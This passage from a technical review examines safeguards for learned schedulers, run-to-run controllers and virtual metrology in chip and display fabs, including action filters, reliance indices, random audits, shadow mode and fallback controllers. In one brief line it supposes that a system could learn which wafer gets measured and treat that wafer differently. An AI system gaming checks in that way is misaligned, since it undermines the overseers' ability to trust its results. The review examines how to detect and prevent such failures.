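Engineers can compensate for an incomplete objective by specifying the task more fully or by checking the results independently of the agent. Most published evidence for these practices comes from simulations and from companies that use or sell the systems, and hardly any of these companies count failures.

### Hard limits

A hard limit is a rule that no amount of reward can outweigh. In the earlier polishing example, a minimum evenness requirement made an incomplete objective harmless. For scheduling agents, a hard limit is usually an action filter, software that removes certain choices before the agent picks one. Kim (2021), in work involving Samsung Display, tested a filter that removes illogical choices in a simulated photolithography area, where tools print patterns on wafers. The filter was also meant to speed up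 learning.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, describe a photolithography scheduler that filtered out unavailable actions and ran for a year in a working OLED plant. The published comparison covers four months at about 480 decisions a day, nearly 60,000 in total. It reports better results on production targets and set-ups, but gives no complete record of failures or of people stepping in. The year of operation shows that such a filter is practical, but the published results don't show how much harm it prevented.

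A filter protects only the properties that engineers have written into it. It allows an optimiser to use all of a permitted tolerance, as the mask-tuning agent partly did. It may also contain bugs. A separately written program that checks the finished schedule would catch some of them, but Liu, Lin and colleagues found no direct evidence of such a program in the systems they examined most closely.

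As another safeguard, the OLED plant had both the learned agent and a conventional rule propose a schedule for each decision, and a fixed formula chose the one with the better production figures. This protects the plant from a weak agent but not from a bad formula. If the formula ignores waiting limits, it will select whichever schedule gains more by breaking them.

### Adjustable weights

An objective with several parts needs a weight for each part. Sood, Kaushik and colleagues describe a scheduling system at the memory-chip maker Micron in which manufacturing engineers supply these weights based on current demand and production plans, for example to favour throughput or shorter production times. This lets a fab correct a trade-off that no longer suits its orders, but changing the weights can't correct for an outcome that has no term in the formula. In Kuhnle and colleagues' simulated work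 centre, a larger weight on short waits sometimes made waits longer, so a fab should check what a new weight does before relying on it.

A different kind of weight keeps a system close to what people already do. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe controllers that their company, Liveline Technologies, has run since 2023 on polymer production lines in the car industry. For each product, they train several control policies on a model of the process and select the one with the highest score:

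score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × Cpk − 0.5 × D

Cpk measures the margin by which a process stays within its specification limits. It is the distance from the process average to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations. D is the average gap between the settings the policy recommends and those the plant used.

The penalty on D makes sense in theory, because a model's errors tend to grow as settings move away from past data. However, it penalises a real improvement as much as a mistake, and it can't correct a fault in established practice.

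In a six-month trial at one plant without this penalty, operators overrode 23% of the policies, although all had met the accuracy and Cpk thresholds. Gu and colleagues evaluated only 15 policies, so operators presumably overrode three or four (20% or 27%). They don't report whether the operators were right, or how often operators override policies chosen with the penalty. The trial is some evidence that the penalty makes policies more acceptable to operators, but not that it improves the products.

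### Acceptance criteria fixed in advance

If engineers decide what counts as success after seeing the results, they can pick a measure that makes the system look good. Penkov and colleagues avoided this by setting the pass mark for their X-ray mirrors before any deposition. Sood and colleagues report that Micron also set acceptance criteria beforehand, and that engineers and the global operations team took part in the tests. They used nearly two months of real scheduling data and kept the last two weeks for evaluation.

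Testing on the latest data is sensible because a fab will use the agent on later lots. But an average lot spends about 12 weeks in a fab, so a two-week test can't follow it from start to finish, and a scheduler that harmed yield at final test could still pass. The support for fixed criteria is mainly logical, as nobody has compared fabs that use them with fabs that don't.

Applied Materials gives the broadest published list of safeguards for scheduling agents. Yedidsion and colleagues describe varying the conditions in each simulated training episode so that the agent doesn't adapt to just one situation. The software regularly saves a version of the agent, tests it on scenarios it has not seen, and helps the user select the best version. It also gathers new factory data, detects when conditions have shifted, and retrains the agent if necessary. Fail-safes are supposed to prevent catastrophic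 failures.

This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it includes no failure data. Yedidsion and colleagues do not say what triggers the fail-safes, how often they have activated, or how many bad agents the tests have rejected. The listed safeguards are reasonable, but the description is weak evidence that they work.

The best score among the saved versions also tends to overstate that version's true performance (the optimiser's curse), so a fab should retest the chosen version on new scenarios, which takes little extra work.

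### Feeding later outcomes back into the objective

If a recipe gives the right thickness but produces poor chips, the problem will eventually show up in electrical tests, final yield or field returns. Engineers can use these results to correct the target, or add them to the objective. This is the most direct remedy for a proxy measure that no longer reflects what the owners want, but it is slow, and the case for it rests on reasoning rather than empirical evidence.

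Detecting a small drop in yield also takes many wafers. Suppose yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and a new recipe lowers it by 0.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with an ordinary statistical test, a fab would need about 1,600 wafers made with each recipe, or more than 60 lots of each. The true number is higher because wafers in the same lot share much of their history. If engineers change ten recipes in the same month, they will also struggle to tell which one lowered the yield, unless they run the old and new versions side by side.

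Field returns arrive even later, and not every customer sends back a failed product. They are still useful because, unlike reported yield, they do not improve when inspection becomes more lenient.

### The reliance and similarity indices

Virtual metrology is hard to monitor because most wafers have no measurement to compare with the prediction. Cheng, Chen and Su (2009) propose two substitutes for this comparison, for use in chip and display plants, in *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*, a patent granted to National Cheng Kung University.

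The reliance index shows how closely two different models agree. Engineers train both, for example a neural network and a simpler regression, on the same measured wafers. For each new wafer, the software draws a normal curve around each prediction and calculates the area that the two curves share. The curves' standard deviation equals that of past measurements. If the predictions are d standard deviations apart, then

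reliance index = 2Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The index is 1 when the models agree exactly, 0.62 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.32 when they are two apart.

To set the threshold, an engineer chooses the largest tolerable error and calculates the index for two predictions that far apart. In the patent's example, a limit of 3% gives a threshold of 0.567, which implies that past measurements had a standard deviation of about 2.6% of their average. For a layer that averages 100 nanometres, predictions of 100 and 101 nanometres would give an index of 0.85 and pass, while predictions of 100 and 105 would give 0.34 and fail.

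Two models can agree even when both are inaccurate. For example, two models that always predicted the average would have a perfect reliance index on every wafer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that using a second model in place of a real measurement causes some errors in the index, and they add the similarity index to compensate.

The similarity index shows how unusual a wafer's sensor readings are compared with those in the training data. (Despite the name, a high value means low similarity.) It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of readings that normally rise and fall together. For two sensors with correlation r, whose readings are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages, the formula is

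similarity index = (z₁² − 2rz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

If the correlation r between two readings is 0.9, the index is 4.2 when both are 2 standard deviations above average, but 80 when one is 2 above and the other 2 below, although neither reading is remarkable by itself. The usual threshold, two to three times the highest index among the training wafers, is fairly lenient. Because the formula squares distances, a wafer can be up to 1.7 times as far from the average as the most unusual training wafer and still pass a threshold of three times the highest index.

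The software combines the two indices into a coloured light.

| Light | Do the two models agree? | Are the sensor readings familiar? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Yes | Yes | Trust the prediction |
| Blue | Yes | No | Check the unusual readings first |
| Yellow | No | Yes | The prediction may be wrong, or the second model may be |
| Red | No | No | Do not trust the prediction |

Cheng and colleagues trained the models in their example on 100 wafers with 24 sensor readings each. They then updated the models with the first wafer of a new lot and predicted the other 24 wafers in that lot. Two wafers got a red light, one a blue light and 21 a green light. For one of the red wafers, the software identified the reading that had deviated most, which would help an engineer find the cause.

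Nobody had measured those 24 wafers, so the example can't show whether the red predictions were wrong or the green ones were right. It does suggest how much extra measurement the lights could lead to. A fab that measured every flagged wafer in this lot would have measured four wafers instead of one.

The indices should work well for detecting a broken sensor or an unfamiliar operating state. They miss changes that don't affect the readings, as in the earlier example of an etch rate that fell after maintenance. In that case, the light would still be green because both models would be wrong in the same way.

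### Using the indices in a controller

A run-to-run controller can use the indices to decide how much to trust each prediction. In *Advanced process control system and method utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index*, Cheng, Kao and Wu (2014) simulated five rounds of 600 wafers on a polishing tool, each with different random conditions. *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* (2013) explains that the five rounds imitate the changes that follow maintenance. When the controller used virtual metrology, only one wafer in 25 had a real measurement. When it also used the indices, it ignored any prediction that failed either threshold.

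| Readings used by the controller | Average Cpk |
|---|---|
| Real measurement of every wafer | 1.80 |
| Predictions, always at full weight | 1.65 |
| Accepted predictions, weight multiplied by the reliance index | 1.72 |
| Accepted predictions, weight multiplied by 1 minus the index | 1.80 |
| First of these two rules for 25 wafers, then the second | 1.78 |

The limits were 15 nanometres on either side of the target. If the process is centred, a rise in Cpk from 1.65 to 1.78 corresponds to a drop in standard deviation from about 3.0 to 2.8 nanometres. The final version did better than full weight in all five rounds, though by only 0.02 in one of them.

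It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the indices. Multiplying the weight by 1 minus the reliance index gives less influence to predictions rated as more reliable. With a threshold of 0.7, it also reduces the weight from 0.35 to at most 0.105. Small corrections suit a steady process, so a controller with a constant low weight and no indices might have done just as well, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test one.

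Their evidence for ignoring bad predictions is more direct. They added extra disturbances to six wafers, and in the two cases they show in detail, the controller that relied on the resulting predictions made an unnecessary correction to the next wafer. These disturbances affected a sensor reading, the kind of fault the indices are designed to catch. Wan and McLoone (2017), in a polishing case study called *Gaussian Process Regression for Virtual Metrology-enabled Run-to-Run Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, also found that a controller did better when it accounted for the reliability of predictions.

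*Applying the AVM System to the TFT-LCD Industry* reports that the wider system was deployed successfully in fifth- and sixth-generation display factories (the generation refers to the size of the glass). This shows that a plant can run such a system. To find out how reliable the green lights are, a plant would have to measure a random sample of green-light sheets and count the wrong predictions.

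### Measurements that the optimiser does not control

An independent measurement is the most general safeguard, because it can reveal a drifting gauge, a drifting model or a shortcut in a defect detector even if nobody has guessed the cause. It works only if the optimiser neither chooses which items people check nor records the results. The sputtering study met the second condition, since people entered every score. Its X-ray measurements exposed a 20% error that did not appear in the tool's log.

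Cheng and colleagues describe measuring the first wafer of a lot, and their later simulation measures the second. A fixed position misses faults that develop later in the lot, and a system that learned the pattern could treat the measured wafer differently. No published case shows a system doing this, but choosing wafers at random would prevent it. However, Su and colleagues found that irregular measurements can make a controller perform worse. A fab can instead measure at regular intervals for control and check a few extra wafers at random, without sending the extra results to the controller.

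For inspection, the equivalent is an audit of items that have already passed. If a share p of them are escapes and an auditor checks n at random with a perfect test, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If the escape rate p is 0.4%, roughly the rate among dies passed by detector B in the earlier comparison, the audit sample n is 748 dies. For rare escapes, n is close to 3/p, so halving the escape rate doubles the number of dies to audit.

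| Share of passed items that are escapes | Items to check with a perfect test | Items to check if the test finds 80% of escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 186 |
| 0.4% | 748 | 935 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,445 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 3.7 million |

If each check takes two minutes, the audit at 0.4% takes 25 hours and the one at 0.01% takes about 1,000 hours. At one in a million, checking a sample is impractical, and a manufacturer has to rely on stress tests and field returns.

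Finding one escape is also much easier than measuring the escape rate. Detector A's escape rate was about 0.2%, so an audit of 748 dies would find about 1.5 escapes on average for A and 3 for B. With counts that small, chance could easily reverse the order. With 4,000 dies the averages are 8 and 16, which is usually enough to tell the detectors apart.

An auditor can save time by checking the passed items that came closest to rejection. If 0.4% of all passed items are defective, and the most suspicious tenth contains 60% of those defects, then 2.4% of the items in that tenth are defective, and checking 124 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this method misses defective items that the detector confidently classifies as good, such as those hidden by a shortcut, so part of the audit should stay random.

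Measurement takes up tool time as well as labour. *Compound Semiconductor's Improve Deposition & Process Control With Minimal Metrology Overhead* describes a polishing controller at the component maker Vishay that saved an hour a day by removing the need for a daily monitoring run. The saving is about 4% of the day, but a daily run can also reveal faults that the controller was not designed to handle, so a fab that drops it should probably keep a less frequent check. Once engineers have used the results of these checks to judge the current virtual metrology model, they can add them to the training data. This would help with the shortage of measured wafers, which Choi and colleagues list among the main difficulties for virtual metrology.

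### Charts of the controller's moves

A fab can chart the controller's adjustments as well as the thickness. This would help detect the drift in the earlier example, where the gauge's readings rose by 0.2 nanometres a run. A simple calculation shows how soon an alarm on the process time would sound.

With a weight of 0.3 and noise of 1 nanometre, ordinary corrections make the process time vary with a standard deviation of about 0.42 seconds. An alarm set at three standard deviations would therefore sound when the time had moved by about 1.3 seconds, which happens around the tenth run, when the film is about 1.4 nanometres too thin.

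The alarm still doesn't show whether the gauge or the tool is drifting. On a tool that normally drifts between cleanings, this limit would cause constant false alarms, so engineers would have to set it around the tool's usual pattern. The chart would also fail to flag a gauge that suddenly began reading 1 nanometre too high, because the controller would shorten the process by only 1 second. The evidence for this practice comes from calculation, but the practice takes little extra work because the controller already records its settings.

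### Trial running without authority

A system in shadow mode makes recommendations but cannot carry them out. Sood and colleagues report that Micron's agent began this way, suggesting changes along with their expected results. Engineers then decided shift by shift whether to follow it, and eventually the agent ran autonomously. According to Liu, Lin and colleagues, the Micron account omits how often the agent failed, how often engineers overrode it, and how long it ran autonomously.

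Shadow mode catches absurd recommendations, missing data and software that does not connect properly. It is much weaker at finding a bad objective, because nobody sees what the recommendations would have done to the factory. The expected results come from a model, which may have the same gaps as the agent.

The shift-by-shift stage could provide better evidence if engineers tossed a coin to decide which shifts follow the agent. If they follow it mainly on quiet shifts, those shifts will look better whatever the agent does. Choosing at random would allow a fair comparison between shifts with and without the agent, although queues left by one shift would still affect the next. Using longer blocks, such as a week, would reduce that problem but take more time.

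A trial also delays the benefits of a good system. Liu, Lin and colleagues describe a scheduler at a Seagate fab that ran in trials from March to May 2022 and continuously from June. Managers gradually gave it more tools and influence as operators confirmed its decisions. The scheduler uses conventional optimisation rather than machine learning, so a learning system may well need a longer trial.

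### Returning to a known rule

The last safeguard is a simple controller that takes over when the learned one fails. In the system that Gu and colleagues describe, a conventional controller runs continuously alongside the learned policy. It takes over if the policy is unavailable or recommends settings outside the permitted range, or if an operator overrides the policy. A retrained model must also beat the current one in tests on past production data before the company installs it, and 22% of retrained models fail these tests.

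The conventional controller has taken over while the company was changing models and, in an early installation, when the learned policy's settings went outside the range operators were comfortable with. Production continued each time. Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents caused by the learned policies, but their figures come from the company's own records and contain little information about smaller losses of quality.

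Two of the three triggers respond to obvious failures, and the third depends on a person noticing a problem. A virtual metrology model that reads 3 nanometres too high leads to settings well inside the permitted range, so the learned controller keeps running. If an operator switched to the simple controller, it would make the same error if it used the same predictions. A fallback for this fault needs a physical measurement, or must hold the recipe at its last verified settings until someone takes one.

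A fallback can also fail when a plant needs it. Liu, Lin and colleagues found more descriptions of backup methods than evidence that they produce an acceptable schedule in time, and one of the backups they describe was never needed in its tests. A fab could test its fallback by switching off the learned system for a few hours at a planned time. Production might suffer slightly, but engineers would learn whether the old rule still works with the current products and tools.
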